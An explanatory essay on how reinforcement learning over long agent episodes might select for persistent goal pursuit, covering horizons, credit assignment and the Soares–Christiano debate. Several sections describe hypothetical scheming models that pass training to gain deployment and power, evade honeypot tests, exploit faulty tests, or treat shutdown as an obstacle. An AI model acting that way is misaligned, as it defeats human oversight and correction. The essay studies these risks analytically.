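# Episode length, sparse rewards and credit assignment in the training of persistent AI agents

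## Episodes, rewards and what persistent steering means

In reinforcement learning, a computer system attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers first applied it widely to language models (neural networks that write text piece by piece) to make single replies more appealing to human raters. They now also use it to train agents, which are language models that work through a task over many steps, running commands, reading the results and choosing the next move.

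Some researchers warn that training on outcomes selects systems that keep pursuing an outcome when something gets in the way, and that a person who tries to correct such a system or switch it off could become another obstacle. The argument looks strongest for long, difficult tasks with a single score at the end. Its strength depends on how long an attempt lasts, when the score arrives, how the algorithm divides credit among thousands of decisions, how often attempts succeed, and what happens when an attempt stops. Writers on this subject often use the same term for several different things, "horizon" most of all, so this section defines the terms first.

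### Persistent steering

Persistent steering is behaviour that keeps working toward the same outcome after setbacks, whatever internal process produces it. Suppose a coding agent must make a broken program pass its tests, and its first repair fails. It shows persistent steering if it reads the error message, tries a different repair, discovers that a software library is missing, installs it and goes back to the repair. An agent that runs the same failing command forty times does not show persistent steering, and neither does one that gives up on the tests and starts tidying the documentation.

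The idea is much older than AI. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared iron filings near a magnet with Romeo on his way to Juliet. Both move in a straight line when nothing blocks them. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against it and stay there, but if a wall blocks Romeo, he climbs it or finds another way round. With Romeo, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified indefinitely". James also compared air bubbles, which rise through water and lodge under an upturned jar, with a frog under the same jar, which explores until it swims back down and out under the rim. The frog has to move away from the air to reach it, and mere attraction would not produce that detour.

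Philosophers later split this into two properties, plasticity and persistence. Mark Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* sets out Ernest Nagel's definitions. A system's behaviour is plastic with respect to some state if the system can reach that state by alternative paths or from different starting positions. It is persistent if the system can, within limits, adjust to events that threaten to keep it from that state. The biologist McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, defines persistence more briefly as returning to a past trajectory after errors, and plasticity as finding the same trajectory from different starting points.

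Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, applied much the same two criteria to AI. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) proposes saying that an AI "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome across a wide array of starting setups (plasticity) and despite a wide variety of obstacles (persistence). People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program already meets the definition within the game, since it steers the board toward checkmate however its opponent moves. Soares also argues that skill at long tasks and wanting of this kind go together, but the definition does not depend on that claim.

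A definition of goal-directedness based on behaviour includes some odd cases. A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any side and after any nudge, so it passes Nagel's two tests, plasticity and persistence. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent of one another. Bedau considers five readings of that condition and finds a counterexample to each. For example, a steel pendulum with a magnet beneath it has two independent restoring forces but is no more goal-directed than a plain pendulum. He concludes that no purely descriptive test can work, because the notion of a goal involves value.

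That is a serious problem for a philosopher looking for the essence of purpose, but a smaller one for questions about training, because steering comes in degrees, as Soares also treats it. The marble can recover from nudges but little else. A pebble halfway down the slope can stop it, as the card stops the filings. An agent that gets past a missing library, a wrong line in the manual and a crashed server is much further along the same scale. The useful question about any agent is which obstacles it gets around and how far it will go to do so.

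The definition also doesn't specify what happens inside the agent. James went further and treated pursuing ends by varying means as the mark of a mind, but an example in his own chapter gives reason for caution. If an experimenter puts acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. Physiologists of James's day disagreed about what to infer from this. Soares makes no claim about internal states, and the philosopher Patrick Suppes, in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, agreed with Nagel that people attribute goal-directedness to behaviour without being able to examine any program that controls it.

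Reinforcement learning gives another reason to begin with behaviour. If the score depends only on the outcome, two systems that act alike earn the same reward, whatever their internal workings. Those workings may still affect what each system does in situations that training never covered.

### One training episode, step by step

An episode is one complete training attempt, from the task prompt to the score. In the coding agent example, the training software copies the broken program onto an isolated computer and gives the model a prompt that describes the fault. The model's action is the text it writes, perhaps some reasoning and then a command. The isolated computer, which is the environment, runs the command and returns the output as an observation. The model then uses the prompt, its own earlier text and the new output to produce its next action. This continues until the model declares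 the job finished or reaches a limit on the number of turns. A checking program then runs the tests and issues the reward, say 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, which the training algorithm uses to update the model. The next episode starts on a fresh copy of the program, and only the change to the model carries over.

The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has seen into its next action. In a language model, the policy is the neural network, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Training relies on this randomness to make repeated attempts at the same task come out differently, so that it can favour what happened in the better ones.

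The basic update, which researchers call the policy gradient, looks like this:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{A}_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

$\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and $\Delta\theta$ for the update to them. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The decisions in the episode run from $t=1$ to $T$. At decision $t$ the agent has seen $s_t$ and takes action $a_t$, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to that action. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ points in the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, which measures how much better the action did than a baseline. The update raises the probability of each action taken in proportion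 to its advantage, and lowers it if the advantage is negative.

The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), by Chenchen Zhang, gives the standard definition of advantage as the reward to expect after taking the action minus the reward to expect from that position in general. If an agent goes on to succeed 40% of the time from a given point, and 55% of the time when it runs the tests before editing anything, then running the tests has an advantage of 0.15. A training algorithm rarely knows these averages. The crudest estimate is the episode's own reward minus a baseline, so that with a baseline of 0.4 every action in a successful attempt gets +0.6 and every action in a failed one gets −0.4. (The usual methods for language models take the baseline from a group of attempts at the same task.)

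Suppose that after a failed repair the policy tries again with probability 0.20 and otherwise gives up. This time it tries again, and the advantage is +0.5. With a learning rate of 1, far larger than anyone would use in practice, one update raises the probability of trying again to about 0.27. An advantage of −0.5 would instead have lowered it from 0.20 to about 0.14. The rule doesn't refer to goals or persistence. It strengthens whichever action went with reward, whether that was retrying or giving up. An action that the policy never tries does not appear in the sum, so the rule cannot strengthen it directly.

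### Three kinds of length

When someone says that AI systems now train on "longer horizons", they could mean any of three quantities.

The episode horizon is the length of the episode, counted in decisions, but what counts as one decision varies. Zhang describes two conventions. For a model that reasons its way to one answer, each token (a word or fragment of a word) counts as an action. For an agent that works with tools, an action is a whole turn, meaning everything the model writes before the environment responds. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a short-sighted training method, uses a definition similar to the second. A step ends when the policy receives a reward or a response that it could take into account, so a proof of ten thousand tokens written without interruption is a single step.

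The optimization horizon is how far ahead the consequences of an action can affect the training update applied to it. One common control over it is the discount factor, $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The return $G_t$ is the total reward credited to the action at step $t$, and each $r$ is the reward at one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts. Farquhar and colleagues call this myopic optimization and note that its effective horizon is one step.

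At the other extreme, a trainer can drop the discount. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that an episode with a fixed last step has a finite total reward, so no discount is needed to keep the sum finite. Dropping it also avoids a built-in preference for early rewards over late ones. The optimization horizon then extends from every action to the end of the episode, and the final reward counts in full toward the first decision.

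So the two horizons can coincide, but they don't have to. Farquhar and colleagues trained language models on two-step tasks using two methods, with the same rewards and episode length. Ordinary reinforcement learning carried the second step's reward back to the first step, while their method did not. A short optimization horizon also does not imply short-sighted behaviour. Developers first train language models only to predict the next token, yet the models still write coherent paragraphs.

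*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) distinguishes two meanings of a finite optimization horizon. In the first, the horizon is the length of the episode, and the best action can change as the end approaches. With three steps left, for example, an investment that pays off in ten is worthless. In the second, the horizon is the planning depth, meaning how many steps ahead the agent plans. The agent might take the first step of the best ten-step plan, then make a new ten-step plan from the state it reaches. The end of the plan is therefore always ten steps away, and the task can run much longer than that.

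The third quantity is the time the task would take a person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports a "time horizon" of this kind, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It describes what a finished model can do and doesn't directly measure the episodes its developers trained it on. Human time and number of decisions tend to rise together, but only loosely. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, allows three hours for fifteen problems, or twelve minutes each. On the 2025 contest, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used an average of about 23,000 tokens per problem, according to Zhang. A phone call to change a booking can also take a person twelve minutes, but it might take an agent only a few hundred tokens.

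### What short, long, sparse and shaped mean in practice

Zhang gives typical sizes for three sorts of attempt.

| Attempt | Turns | Tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chat reply | 1 | about 500 | a graded score from a model trained on human preferences |
| A hard contest problem in mathematics | 1 | about 23,000 | right or wrong |
| A software repair with tools | about 64 | about 131,000 | success or failure |

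The software figures come from one reported setup on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming faults, and other setups will differ. The token count probably includes error messages and files that the agent read, so the agent itself would have generated fewer tokens. Even so, the comparison depends heavily on the unit. In tokens, the mathematical solution is 46 times as long as the chat reply, and the software repair is almost six times as long as the solution. In turns, the chat reply and the solution are equally short, and only the repair is long. Turns matter for persistent steering because they are where events outside the model can disrupt its work. A model writing a proof can make a mistake and correct it, but it won't encounter a failed tool or a missing file halfway through.

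A reward is sparse when there are few scores for many decisions. The usual form is the terminal reward, a single score at the end of the episode. Each of the three attempts in the table receives one score, but it covers 500 tokens in the first and 131,000 in the last, so sparseness is a matter of degree. Zhang calls the chat score dense, presumably because it grades every reply on a scale, while a mathematics checker only passes or fails an answer. The chat score still arrives at the end of the episode, like the other two.

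Shaped reward is extra reward during the episode to guide learning. In one of their tasks, Farquhar and colleagues had a model write tests for a programming problem and then write the program. They could have scored only the finished program, but they also scored the tests for validity and correctness after the first step. In another task, a small grid world, an agent earns 1 for pushing a block into a hole and loses 0.01 on every step. A ten-step solution earns 0.90 and a twenty-step one 0.80, which favours speed. But frequent reward doesn't always help an agent learn which moves were useful, and this penalty doesn't because it is the same for good and bad moves.

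Episode length and reward sparseness also vary independently. A trainer could score each of the 64 turns in a software repair, if there were a reliable way to judge a half-finished repair, while a three-turn task might get no score until it ends. Software repair as Zhang describes it is extreme in both respects, with dozens of turns, any of which can go wrong, and a single pass or fail at the end.

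## The argument that training on long tasks selects for persistent steering

Because the policy gradient can strengthen giving up as readily as trying again, an argument that training produces persistent steering has to show that steering earns more reward than its rivals. The simplest rival is a fixed routine, a set sequence of actions that the agent carries out whatever happens on the way. The argument then has four steps:

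1. Training strengthens behaviour that raises the outcome score.
2. On a short or predictable task, a fixed routine scores as well as steering, so the reward does not favour either.
3. On a long task full of surprises, something eventually happens that the routine does not cover. An agent that works its way back to the outcome can still succeed, while the routine fails. (Length enters here.)
4. Training on long, surprising tasks therefore strengthens steering at the expense of fixed routines, whatever process inside the agent produces the steering.

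The third step requires tasks to be unpredictable as well as long. An assembly line can run for months on a fixed routine because the factory is controlled to prevent surprises. Suppose that each turn of a task has $b$ possible outcomes that call for different responses, and that the task lasts $T$ turns. A plan made entirely in advance must then cover $b^T$ possible courses of events. If $b = 1$, there is only one course, however long the task lasts. If $b = 3$, a five-turn task has 243 courses, few enough to list in a small file, while a 64-turn software repair has about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$.

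This calculation overstates the difficulty, because many courses of events call for the same response. The rule "if a library is missing, install it" covers an enormous number of them. The serious alternative to steering on long tasks is therefore a large collection of such rules, and the argument is incomplete without a reason why that collection would fall short too.

### Soares on plans and obstacles

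The best-known version of the argument is *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Soares wrote it in November 2023 for people who thought language models didn't seem to want much, and who asked when those who had warned about goal-driven agents would change their minds. He replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that the two observations were "more-or-less the same fact". He argued that an AI that succeeded at such tasks without having more wants, in his behaviourist sense, would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

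Soares's reason is the third step above. The world keeps interfering with plans, so an agent that drifts toward a new target at each obstacle won't reliably reach its original one. He also thinks humans evolved to have wants because wants keep working when circumstances change. For example, people who want a good meal look for other food when hunters have wiped out the usual prey.

In an earlier comment, which a reader quoted under the post, Soares used biological research to explain why even a clever planner couldn't work everything out beforehand. A complete plan would need a branch for every possible result of every experiment, and there would soon be too many to write down. It would also take too long to prepare, because a surprising result often calls for rethinking the subject, and the planner would have to do that rethinking even for results that never occur. A reasoner who looks at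 the actual results is a compressed form of the plan. If someone asks even a very capable system for a full plan, Soares expects it to find none, run out of memory or time, propose running a reasoner as the work proceeds, or ask for observations as they arrive and return one action at a time. In the last two cases, something still has to steer during the work.

This argument gives good reason to think that an agent on a long, surprising task must respond to events, but weaker reason to think that the model inside the agent must hold on to a distant target. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, suggested asking the system at each step which action would now best serve the aim. The whole arrangement would then steer toward the aim, but the model might only be trying to give good answers. Greenblatt compared this to a corporation, which can pursue an aim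 for decades while its employees try to please their managers. Another commenter objected that a chain of employees pleasing managers involves plenty of wanting. Greenblatt agreed but doubted that any of it had to be long-run, and he thought the distinction mattered a lot for how dangerous such a system would be.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports an experiment relevant to whether long tasks call for the skills that Soares describes. The researchers hypothesised that robust performance on long tasks depends on simpler capabilities, including persistence and adaptability, and built small artificial tests for these. Agents' scores on one adaptability test, modelled on developmental psychology, correlated with SWE-bench scores at $r = 0.95$. That fits Soares's account, but three other tests also correlated with SWE-bench above 0.8. Better models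 tend to be better at most things, so general competence could explain much of these correlations. The researchers call the results preliminary.

Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that an agent can steer well enough to succeed in training without steering toward the outcome its trainers rewarded. Evolution favoured people who left many descendants, and gave them desires for food, warmth and admiration. When people later invented contraception, it showed that they had never been steering toward descendants as such. He expects trained AIs likewise to end up with a tangle of aims that correlated with reward in training.

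### Harris's three factors

Soares writes about what success requires and says little about how training works. Alec Harris says more about training in a May 2026 essay, which begins with pretraining, the initial training on next-token prediction. The text is fixed in advance, so the model's guess at one token cannot make a later one easier to predict. A model reading a detective story gains nothing by steering the plot toward a murderer it has already guessed. Harris therefore calls pretraining blind to consequences. He accepts that a pretrained model may seek power, since it can imitate people who do, but argues that pretraining doesn't reward it for the results.

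Reinforcement learning does reward results. On average, it credits an action according to how much the action raised the final reward, including through its effects on the world. Harris names three factors that determine how far this moves a model away from imitation:

- **The share of reinforcement learning.** The more of the computing budget goes to it, as opposed to pretraining and to fine-tuning on example answers, the more the model learns to take consequences into account.
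- **The length of the tasks.** On short tasks an action's later effects matter little beside its immediate merits.
- **The general problem-solving that the tasks demand.** This affects whether the habit of weighing consequences carries over from one kind of task to another.

The second factor matters only if the optimization horizon grows with the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final reward of a 1,000-step episode is multiplied by only about 0.00004 when it is credited to the first action. Harris's argument applies most directly when trainers use a discount factor of 1 or very close to it.

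Harris also thinks that current models have a buffer. Pretraining comes first and seems to have a deeper effect, and a decent character doesn't hurt performance much, since a model can be kind and still good at mathematics. He still expects developers to use up this buffer, because systems that optimise for outcomes are useful for making money and for building better AI. He suggests, as early signs, an agent that resists distraction in the middle of a task, or one that begins by logging in to the server it will need. Those are weak signs, because any competent worker does the same. Harris doesn't measure the three factors, so his essay gives reasons to expect each to matter but doesn't show how much.

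### Christiano's objection that competence matters more than length

The most substantial criticism came from Paul Christiano, in the comments on Soares's post. He helped develop the methods for training language models on human ratings and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

He disputes that length is the important variable. He agrees that more powerful systems are more likely to want things in the behaviourist sense, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward across a wide variety of contexts is likely to want reward itself, something that consistently accompanies reward, or something that is consistently a useful step towards it. He thinks this is much closer to a tautology than Soares's claim is. The tendency should grow as models become more competent, and it is not specific to long tasks. Researchers can therefore look for evidence in every new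 language model, without waiting for systems that can run an engineering project.

If one model were trained on a million short tasks of every sort and another on a few very long tasks that closely resemble each other, Christiano's account predicts that the first would be more likely to develop a general pursuit of reward, while Soares's predicts the second. In practice, longer tasks are also more varied, because an agent that spends 64 turns repairing software passes through dozens of different situations. Separating the effects of length and variety would take an experiment that lengthens the tasks while holding their variety fixed.

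Christiano also complained that Soares had avoided the question he set out to answer. If AI systems could neither want things nor do long tasks, we would learn nothing from their not wanting things. But they were already doing longer and longer tasks, so people who had expected goal-driven agents should be changing their minds at least somewhat. He asked for a task that AI could not do before it wanted things, and guessed that it would be something like going to the moon. He expected Soares to still be writing the same kind of post after AI had sped up research tenfold. He was unimpressed by Soares's other example, a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing, because a writer can decide what will happen, make a note of it, and then plant the hints.

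Christiano's other main objection concerns the word "want". Language-model agents already revise their plans when they meet obstacles, and they do so for whichever goal the prompt sets. If a new prompt can redirect a system, its user controls what it wants. Arguments for AI risk depend on a different kind of wanting, which people can't control or test for. Christiano thought Soares's post was persuasive because it switched between these two meanings. People who called language models unambitious mostly knew that a prompt could set them working toward a goal. They meant that the models didn't seem to have preferences about their own training, or coherent preferences over time.

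This objection seems right about risk, but it does not refute the four-step argument. Persistent steering, as defined here, includes steering toward whatever the prompt asks for. In the usual training setup the task changes from episode to episode, so the reward favours an agent that pursues the outcome in its current prompt. Training could greatly strengthen that disposition and still produce a system that people can redirect with a one-sentence instruction.

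### Chess, and whether wanting implies a loss of control

One commenter used Soares's own example of chess to argue against him. A chess program will do nothing to stop someone from flipping the board over, swapping two pieces or refusing to move the pieces for it. If such a program counts as wanting to win, then we can't infer anything about a system's behaviour in the real world from the fact that it wants something. If it doesn't count, then a system can make excellent long-range plans without wanting anything.

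On the selection argument, a chess program learns to get around the obstacles that occur in its training games, which are all legal moves. No training game includes a person who flips the board, so training never rewards a response to one. The program wants to win, in the behaviourist sense, only against the kinds of obstacle it can recognise and act on. The same reasoning should apply to a coding agent whose training includes missing libraries and crashed servers but no people who interrupt it. The argument's four steps don't establish whether skill at getting around technical obstacles generalises to getting around people.

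Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster then at OpenAI, defended Soares by separating two questions: whether the ability to do long tasks goes together with wanting, and whether people will be able to see and control what such systems want. He thought Soares was right about the first, and that Christiano and Greenblatt were arguing about the second. In his view, a system that wanted exactly what its prompt asked for and reasoned in readable text would be very safe, but it would still want things. He saw wanting as a matter of degree, and thought that a language model in a program that lets it plan and act already wants things to some degree.

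Much of this argument depends on a condition that Greenblatt raised in his reply. In the agents of 2023, people wrote the prompts and the surrounding software that kept the model on its task, and anyone could read the intermediate goals in the model's written reasoning. He said this safeguard would disappear if developers did a great deal of reinforcement learning and the agents drew most of their power from it. Kokotajlo agreed. Developers now train models directly on tasks of many turns, so Greenblatt's exception may now apply. How far it applies depends on the balance that Harris describes in his first factor.

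Christiano also objected to this defence because Soares had called the absence of wanting a near-contradiction, which is a much stronger claim than a correlation. He has a point, since the title's claim that the two correlate is easier to defend than the text's claim that they are the same fact.

### The predictions made in 2023

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked Soares for predictions that could turn out false, and offered his own. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that won at least half of blind comparisons with a novel picked at random from a typical American bookshop. The judges could be people, or language models that agreed with people at least 70% of the time on similar work. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, an AI about as tool-like as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could do it.

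The date has passed, and nobody appears to have published a contest on those terms, so the first prediction remains open. Other commenters immediately objected to the second, pointing out that the disagreement was almost entirely about the term "tool-like", which had no measure. One thought that a measure would require substantial scientific progress. Turner answered that he only wanted terms for a bet, with people as judges and unclear cases left unresolved. He suggested polling AI researchers on how much a system seemed to want things.

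He also predicted, with some sarcasm, that by the same date someone would have offered a new defence of the views held around Soares's institute, and that a range of people still wouldn't have changed their minds. Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky published a book defending those views in September 2025. The prediction was easy to get right, so it is little evidence of who was correct.

One of Turner's reasons for his main forecast has held up less well. He expected most real-world agency to come from software that prompts a model to plan, criticise its plan, act and review the result, and little to come from the model itself. That software is still in use, but training on complete multi-turn tasks now builds some of the same behaviour into the model's weights.

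### Different motives behind the same reward

In the fourth step of the argument, training selects steering "whatever process inside the agent produces it", which covers some very different agents. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood Research, offer a way to compare them in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They call any computation inside an AI that influences its actions a cognitive pattern. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions the AI believes will lead to some result. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word only to describe how the AI acts, without assuming that it has a separate part that stores motives.

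Mallen and Shlegeris use the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of test cases passed plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the work. They draw a chain of causes and effects. The agent's actions affect the tests and the rating, which make up the reward. The reward leads the algorithm to strengthen the patterns behind those actions, and those patterns then influence what the AI does in deployment, which has further effects on the world. A motivation aimed at any point along this chain can do well, provided that pursuing it also brings reward. Under these assumptions, they find that three kinds of motivation can earn the maximum reward.

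| Motivation | Why it scores well in training | What it might do in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, or selection itself | The agent aims directly at what the algorithm strengthens | Probably keep doing whatever would score well |
| A long-term goal, which the AI can serve only if developers deploy it (scheming) | High reward is a step toward deployment | Try to gain lasting power, which helps with almost any long-term goal |
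| A patchwork of narrow aims and habits | Each piece covers some situations, and together they cover all of them | Depends on the pieces, but possibly much the same as in training |

All three agents could install the same missing library, pass the same tests and receive the same reward, and all three would count as steering persistently. The argument therefore holds even if a model merely has good habits, but it does not establish which of the three a developer has trained.

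Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason why training might not favour patchworks of narrow motives. When the AI enters a new training environment, it may lack the habit that would score well there but still know which actions would earn reward. Training then strengthens the more general motive, which already works. They compare this to the way a language model learns general patterns of text, which help with every document, more than it memorises any single one. But if developers use only a few reward schemes, one narrow motive for each could be enough. This account supports Christiano, because the outcome depends on the diversity of training situations. Longer episodes favour the general motive to the extent that they bring more kinds of situation.

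Training can also select against what developers intend. If one of twenty tests is wrong, an agent that writes correct code passes nineteen, while an agent that writes whatever the tests accept passes all twenty. Training the agent to steer more persistently toward the score would then make it better at behavior the developers did not want.

The motivation that would earn the most reward won't necessarily appear in training. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection to the evidence in Bayesian reasoning, which adjusts a starting probability without replacing it. Current models probably never learn some tricks that would earn reward, because they never try them during training. A single general motive may be simpler for a network to represent than many habits, which favours reward-seeking and scheming. Habits are faster to use, though, and an agent that aims directly at reward needs less reasoning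 than a schemer, which has to work out how the current task serves its long-term goal. Developers also test models before release, and could credibly offer high reward for harmful behaviour. A pure reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, but a schemer that wants deployment has a reason to refuse, so the test could end up favouring schemers if developers have no other way to find them.

The model leaves out some possibilities, as its creators acknowledge. Early training might shape what an AI tries later, so that it never again tries a trick it was once caught using, even in a subtle form that would have earned reward. In that case the reward available at the end would be a poor guide to the motives that emerge. The analysis also does not directly address episode length, so it can't settle whether longer tasks favour one of the three motivations over the others.

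### From steering to power-seeking

Soares and Harris both draw conclusions that go beyond steering. Soares argues that a system that has become good at removing obstacles will treat a person who tries to shut it down as another obstacle. Harris relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, are useful for almost any final goal. He concludes that agents that optimise for outcomes will seek power. Neither conclusion follows from the four steps, which concern the obstacles an agent must overcome to earn reward in training.

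In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that are often conflated. Goal Realization holds that certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit holds that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, an agent with several aims may decline to pursue one at the expense of the others.

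People often try to close the gap by arguing that developers will deploy AI with the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that a small error isn't enough. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that wouldn't lead it to disempower anyone. The argument works only if the system hardly minds disempowering people, or values something else so highly that it outweighs the harm. He accepts that training can go wrong, as when an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But he thinks that such examples often depend on very simple systems and that language models understand instructions far better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

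That exchange is weak evidence about agents that go through long reinforcement learning. Answering one question about a horrible plan is a short task with an obvious right answer. The worry concerns an agent that has spent hundreds of turns on a job and finds that a rule or a person is keeping it from the reward. Such an agent might know the right answer and still not act on it. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that those who predict catastrophe need to give an argument about degree.

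Some researchers have tried to use mathematics to supply one. The best-known theorems come from a 2021 paper by Alex Turner, who also made the predictions about novels. A toy case shows their main idea. An agent can shut down for good or enter a room with two places to rest, and it cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these three end states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the agent prefers to shut down in those two and stay on in the other four. More generally, for most ways of shuffling the rewards among states, the best policy tends to keep more options open, whereas shutting down removes all of them.

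Thorstad has three objections. First, avoiding shutdown would explain why a system bent on takeover is hard to stop, but not why it would be bent on takeover. Second, he imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. The theorem then implies that most shufflings of the rewards favour going to Dreamland. Either this is an easy solution to the problem, or counting options is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do. Third, an agent acts on the values it has, so we learn little about its behaviour by counting how it would act under shuffled values. This objection is especially strong here, because the selection argument depends on training favouring some dispositions over others, and a count that treats all reward assignments alike leaves that out.

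An agent may also pursue an outcome without trying to protect that pursuit. One commenter under Soares's post compared many human wants to an apple pie business that forms when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, with no drive to keep itself going. Another replied that the owner's desire for money or status does persist. A trained agent could resemble the business, working hard at a repair until the task ends or someone cancels it, or it could resemble the owner. Rewarding finished repairs is compatible with either.

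In a 2024 review of Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepted that investors want the same trait that worries safety researchers, but denied that this proves disaster will follow. He argued that an AI could want both to finish a long task and to act with integrity, and that integrity could win when the two conflict. Its builders could in principle shape its desires so that turning on people never appeals to it, though he has doubts about doing this in practice. Or people could choose not to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own, and keep a human in the loop despite the economic pressure to remove one.

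## How longer episodes reward recovery from setbacks

How much better steering does than a fixed routine on a long task depends on how often setbacks occur and how often the agent gets past them. Suppose that each step brings, with probability $e$, a setback that ruins the attempt unless the agent recovers. An agent that never recovers finishes a task of $T$ steps only if it meets no setback at all:

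$$P_{\text{never recovers}} = (1-e)^T$$

An agent that recovers from a fraction $r$ of setbacks fails at a given step only when a setback occurs and its recovery fails, which has probability $e(1-r)$. Its chance of finishing is therefore

$$P_{\text{recovers}} = \bigl(1-e(1-r)\bigr)^T$$

The comparison of the two agents below assumes a setback on 2% of steps and recovery from 90% of setbacks. These rates are illustrative, not measured.

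| Steps | Never recovers | Recovers from 90% of setbacks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 98% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 13% | 82% | 6.2 |
| 500 | 0.004% | 37% | about 9,000 |

The ratio grows without limit. When $e$ is small it is close to $\exp(erT)$, so it depends on the number of setbacks the agent can expect to overcome. But the gap in percentage points peaks at about 70 near step 127 and then shrinks, because even the recovering agent begins to fail often. Recovery also raises the task length that an agent has an even chance of finishing from 34 steps to 346. In general, it multiplies the length an agent can manage by about $1/(1-r)$.

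The second formula depends only on the product $e(1-r)$, so an agent that never recovers but meets setbacks on just 0.2% of steps finishes tasks as often as the recovering agent. A reward for finishing therefore favors neither. Long tasks reward care as well as recovery, and recovery is necessary only for setbacks that care cannot prevent, such as a crashed server. If half of the 2% setback rate has outside causes, a perfectly careful agent that never recovers finishes 37% of 100-step tasks and under 1% of 500-step tasks.

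### What the formula assumes

The formula treats setbacks as independent and equally likely on every task. Suppose instead that half of all tasks have no setbacks and the other half have one on 4% of steps, which keeps the average at 2%. The agent that never recovers then finishes 51% of 100-step tasks, and the agent that can recover finishes 83%. At 500 steps the figures are 50% and 57%. The 9,000-fold advantage that the formula gives at that length almost disappears because half the tasks don't require recovery and both agents usually fail the rest.

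One setback can also cause another. A wrong assumption about a database at step 3 might spoil a query at step 40 and a report at step 90. The risk of another setback then rises during the attempt, and the best time to recover is early, before anything looks wrong.

Recovery takes no steps in the formula, but it does for a real agent. If each recovery takes ten extra steps, with the same risk of further setbacks, success at 100 steps falls from 82% to 78%. If it takes fifty, success falls to 45%.

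The limit on an episode's length can matter more than the number of steps recovery takes. If each recovery takes ten steps and the limit is 110, an agent on a 100-step task has time to recover once, and it succeeds about 33% of the time. A tight limit favours avoiding trouble or patching it quickly over going back to repair the cause. So a developer who lengthens tasks without raising the limit could weaken the reward for recovery.

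### Success and task length in real agents

The main data on how success falls with length come from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested agents on tasks in software, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and compared their success with the time that each task takes a person. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fits these results about as well as METR's own curve does. In his model an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of human working time, so its success rate falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

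$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $t$ is the time that the task takes a person and $h$ is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The formula also predicts that the length for 80% success is 0.32 times the length for 50% success. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, METR measured 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

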